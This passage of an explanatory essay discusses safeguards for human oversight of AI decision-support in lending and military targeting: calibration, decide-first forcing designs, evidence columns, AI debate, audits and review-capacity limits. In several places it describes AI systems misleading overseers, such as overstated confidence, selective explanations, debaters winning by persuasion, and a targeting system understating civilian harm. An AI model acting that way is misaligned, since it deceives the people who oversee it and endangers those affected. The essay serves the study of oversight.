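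An overall error rate also doesn't tell the officer which files to worry about. Calibrated confidence can help with that. A system is calibrated if its recommendations are right as often as its stated confidence implies:

P(right, given stated confidence p) = p

Suppose a calibrated lending system is 95 per cent confident about 700 files and 65 per cent confident about 300.

| Stated confidence | Files | Right | Wrong |
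|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| 65% | 300 | 195 | 105 |

An officer who has time to examine only 300 files can review 105 of the 140 mistakes by choosing the less certain files, compared with about 42 by choosing at random.

A vendor could win more agreement by overstating the system's confidence. But the bank can later check a percentage against its records, which it cannot do with a confident tone. If only 80 per cent of the "95 per cent" recommendations turn out to be right, the stated confidence was too high. This check takes years for a three-year loan, and it covers only the applicants who received one. Even a perfectly calibrated system can be useless if, for example, it gives every applicant the average risk of default, because the officer cannot use it to tell them apart.

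Probasco and colleagues recommend wording predictions carefully. A system could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same three warning signs, rather than tell a commander that there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. The commander can then check whether the signs are really present and whether the past cases resemble this one.

Some evidence, such as a link to the bank statement that shows a disputed debt, requires no trust in the system. But the vendor still chooses which links to include, so the officer also needs to look at part of the file on her own.

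### Making people decide first

Changing the order of steps in a decision takes less work than building a new model. The officer could record her own decision before she sees the system's recommendation. Doctors use checklists and pauses for a similar purpose. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, automatic judgement and make people think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system suggested a replacement, with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Under the forcing designs, participants had to either decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button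 to request it. Other participants saw the advice at once or had no AI system.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI system was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of participants who found the right ingredient. But participants without an AI system did far better on those questions, so the advice still misled many people.

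The forcing designs didn't improve accuracy overall, seemingly because they made participants more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. By a rough calculation from the averages, when the AI system was right, participants found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the advice at once, and about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing design. A bank would gain from a forcing design if its worst losses came from the system's mistakes, but it shouldn't expect to make more correct decisions in total.

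As in the earlier experiment on the fat content of meals, participants tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they caught fewer mistakes. Too much friction can add to people's mental load and reduce their performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

The benefit depended partly on whether people enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI system was wrong, only those who do improved significantly at choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent. Both groups improved at finding the ingredient alone.

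The table combines the three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so it doesn't show the effect of deciding first on its own. In the experiment on car prices by Matschak and colleagues, all participants judged each price before getting advice, yet advice that was right only half the time did them more harm than good. This shows that advice can lead people to abandon an answer they have already committed to. It doesn't show that deciding first was useless, because nobody was tested without making a first judgement.

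Deciding first also gives the bank a record of the officer's judgement before and after the advice, which is useful even if she isn't careful. If officers start changing their minds more often after a vendor updates the wording, and the recommendations are no better, the bank has evidence that the new wording is causing the change. The software should hide her first judgement from the system, which might otherwise adjust its advice to match.

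### Showing evidence for more than one option

Most systems argue for a single recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that they should show evidence for and against several options and leave the weighing to the person. For a loan, the screen might look like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Approve £10,000 | Good income, nine years at one address | Two missed payments, heavy debts |
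| Approve £5,000 | Repayments fit within income | Two missed payments |
| Decline | Two missed payments, heavy debts | Good income, steady job |

Listing the points for and against an applicant in separate columns would make it much harder to get away with a selective explanation, like the earlier one that mentioned only the applicant's strengths, because an empty column would look suspicious. The layout also suits an interpretable model such as a scorecard, which already consists of points for and against.

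But whoever fills in the columns can still bias them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, so a vendor could list six minor points on one side and two major ones on the other without writing anything false. An officer with forty files to clear may also count the points instead of weighing them. And if the columns don't give her a better idea of how much a missed payment matters, she may decide less accurately than the system would have.

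Debate goes further by having one AI adviser argue for approval and another for refusal, while the officer judges between them. Each adviser has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. If the first relies on the applicant's steady job, the second will bring up the missed payments.

A debate between two AI advisers can fail to protect a loan decision in several ways. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same problem, so neither will mention it. One adviser may win with a weaker case because it argues more persuasively, especially if the developers trained both advisers on human approval. The advisers may also agree on every fact in the file but disagree about whether the applicant will default, which leaves the loan officer with a prediction she still can't check.

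Even a good judge can make matters worse if the system is usually right. Suppose an officer picks the right side in 80 per cent of debates. If all 1,000 files in the earlier example were debated, the officer would be right about 800 of them, while the calibrated system was right about 860.

| Policy | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 860 |
| Hold a debate on every file | 800 |
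| Hold a debate only on the 300 uncertain files | 665 + 240 = 905 |

Debate helps here only where the judge is more reliable than the system. A bank would have to measure the judge's success rate on bank files whose outcomes it already knows before relying on debate.

### Audits, second opinions and training

An independent auditor can run tests that a loan officer has no time for, such as changing one fact in a thousand files or comparing how officers respond to different wordings. In Catalonia, outside auditors found that RisCanvi missed many of the people who later reoffended and wrongly flagged foreigners and Spanish nationals at different rates. They recommended replacing it with CatBoost. Singh and Castillo later showed that a points-based model would do nearly as well, so the auditors were right about the fault but probably too quick to recommend a black box.

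A second opinion works best if the second person doesn't see the system's advice. If one bank officer misses half of the system's mistakes and another independently misses half of those, 25 per cent get through. If the same persuasive text misleads both officers in the same cases, 50 per cent still get through.

Appeals bring in someone with a strong interest in finding mistakes, but only after the harm has begun. They also depend on what that person can find out. Singh and Castillo note that neither prisoners nor the staff who assess them can usually see the scoring rule, which makes a score hard to contest. An institution can publish an interpretable model, which may help appeals more than any explanation of a single decision.

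Training offers limited protection. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand. A form that prompts an officer for her own judgement first does so with every decision, so she doesn't have to remember her training when she is tired at the end of the week.

Some decisions may be better without AI. Rudin considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. That rule wouldn't cover cases where both perform badly. Probasco and colleagues point out that a system learning to predict uprisings would have at most a few hundred past examples, compared with vast records for the weather, and that human behaviour doesn't follow physical laws. A commander would lose little by refusing a system's help with such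 a prediction.

### When there are only minutes to decide

Most of these protections take time, and military commanders often have very little. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a military system might combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to attack it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the system offers a revised plan with a weapon that is available immediately but has a larger blast radius. The officers must then weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

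A person formally makes the decision, but the system has already chosen which targets and weapons she considers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover systems that only advise. They also warn that such a system might give officers the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. This would be cognitive hacking with lethal consequences, even if no one designed the system to do it.

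They recommend making a named person accountable for each attack that involves the system, and requiring careful human review of every target it generates. The second rule runs into simple arithmetic:

targets people can review = reviewers × minutes available ÷ minutes per review

Three analysts who each spend 15 minutes on a target can review 12 targets in an hour. If the system proposes 100 in that hour, they must either leave 88 unreviewed or spend less than two minutes on each of the 100. A rule that requires careful review therefore protects people only if it also limits how many targets the system may propose or the unit may act on.

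Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the armed forces to keep the system's written reasoning. These records could help investigators reconstruct what officers saw before a mistaken strike. They are a weaker guide to why the system chose the target, because language models' written reasoning often omits factors that influenced their output.

Because there is little time during an operation, much of the protection has to be in place beforehand. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set criteria in advance for when a unit may use the system, and withdraw it if conditions change. Operators would have to qualify through study and practice, and their unit would need regular certification. A safety officer would track known faults and record incidents, some of which the armed forces should publish so that others can learn from them. These measures are practical because they resemble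 those armed forces already use for other weapons, but the paper does not test how many mistakes they would prevent.

Pressure can also undo these safeguards. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israeli forces supervised an AI targeting system extensively before October 2023 but afterwards stopped reviewing its targets individually. If those reports are accurate, a change of policy removed the safeguard without any change to the software. A commander who wants review to continue during a crisis has to decide beforehand what her unit will do when there isn't time for it. The safest default is to treat unreviewed targets as unapproved.
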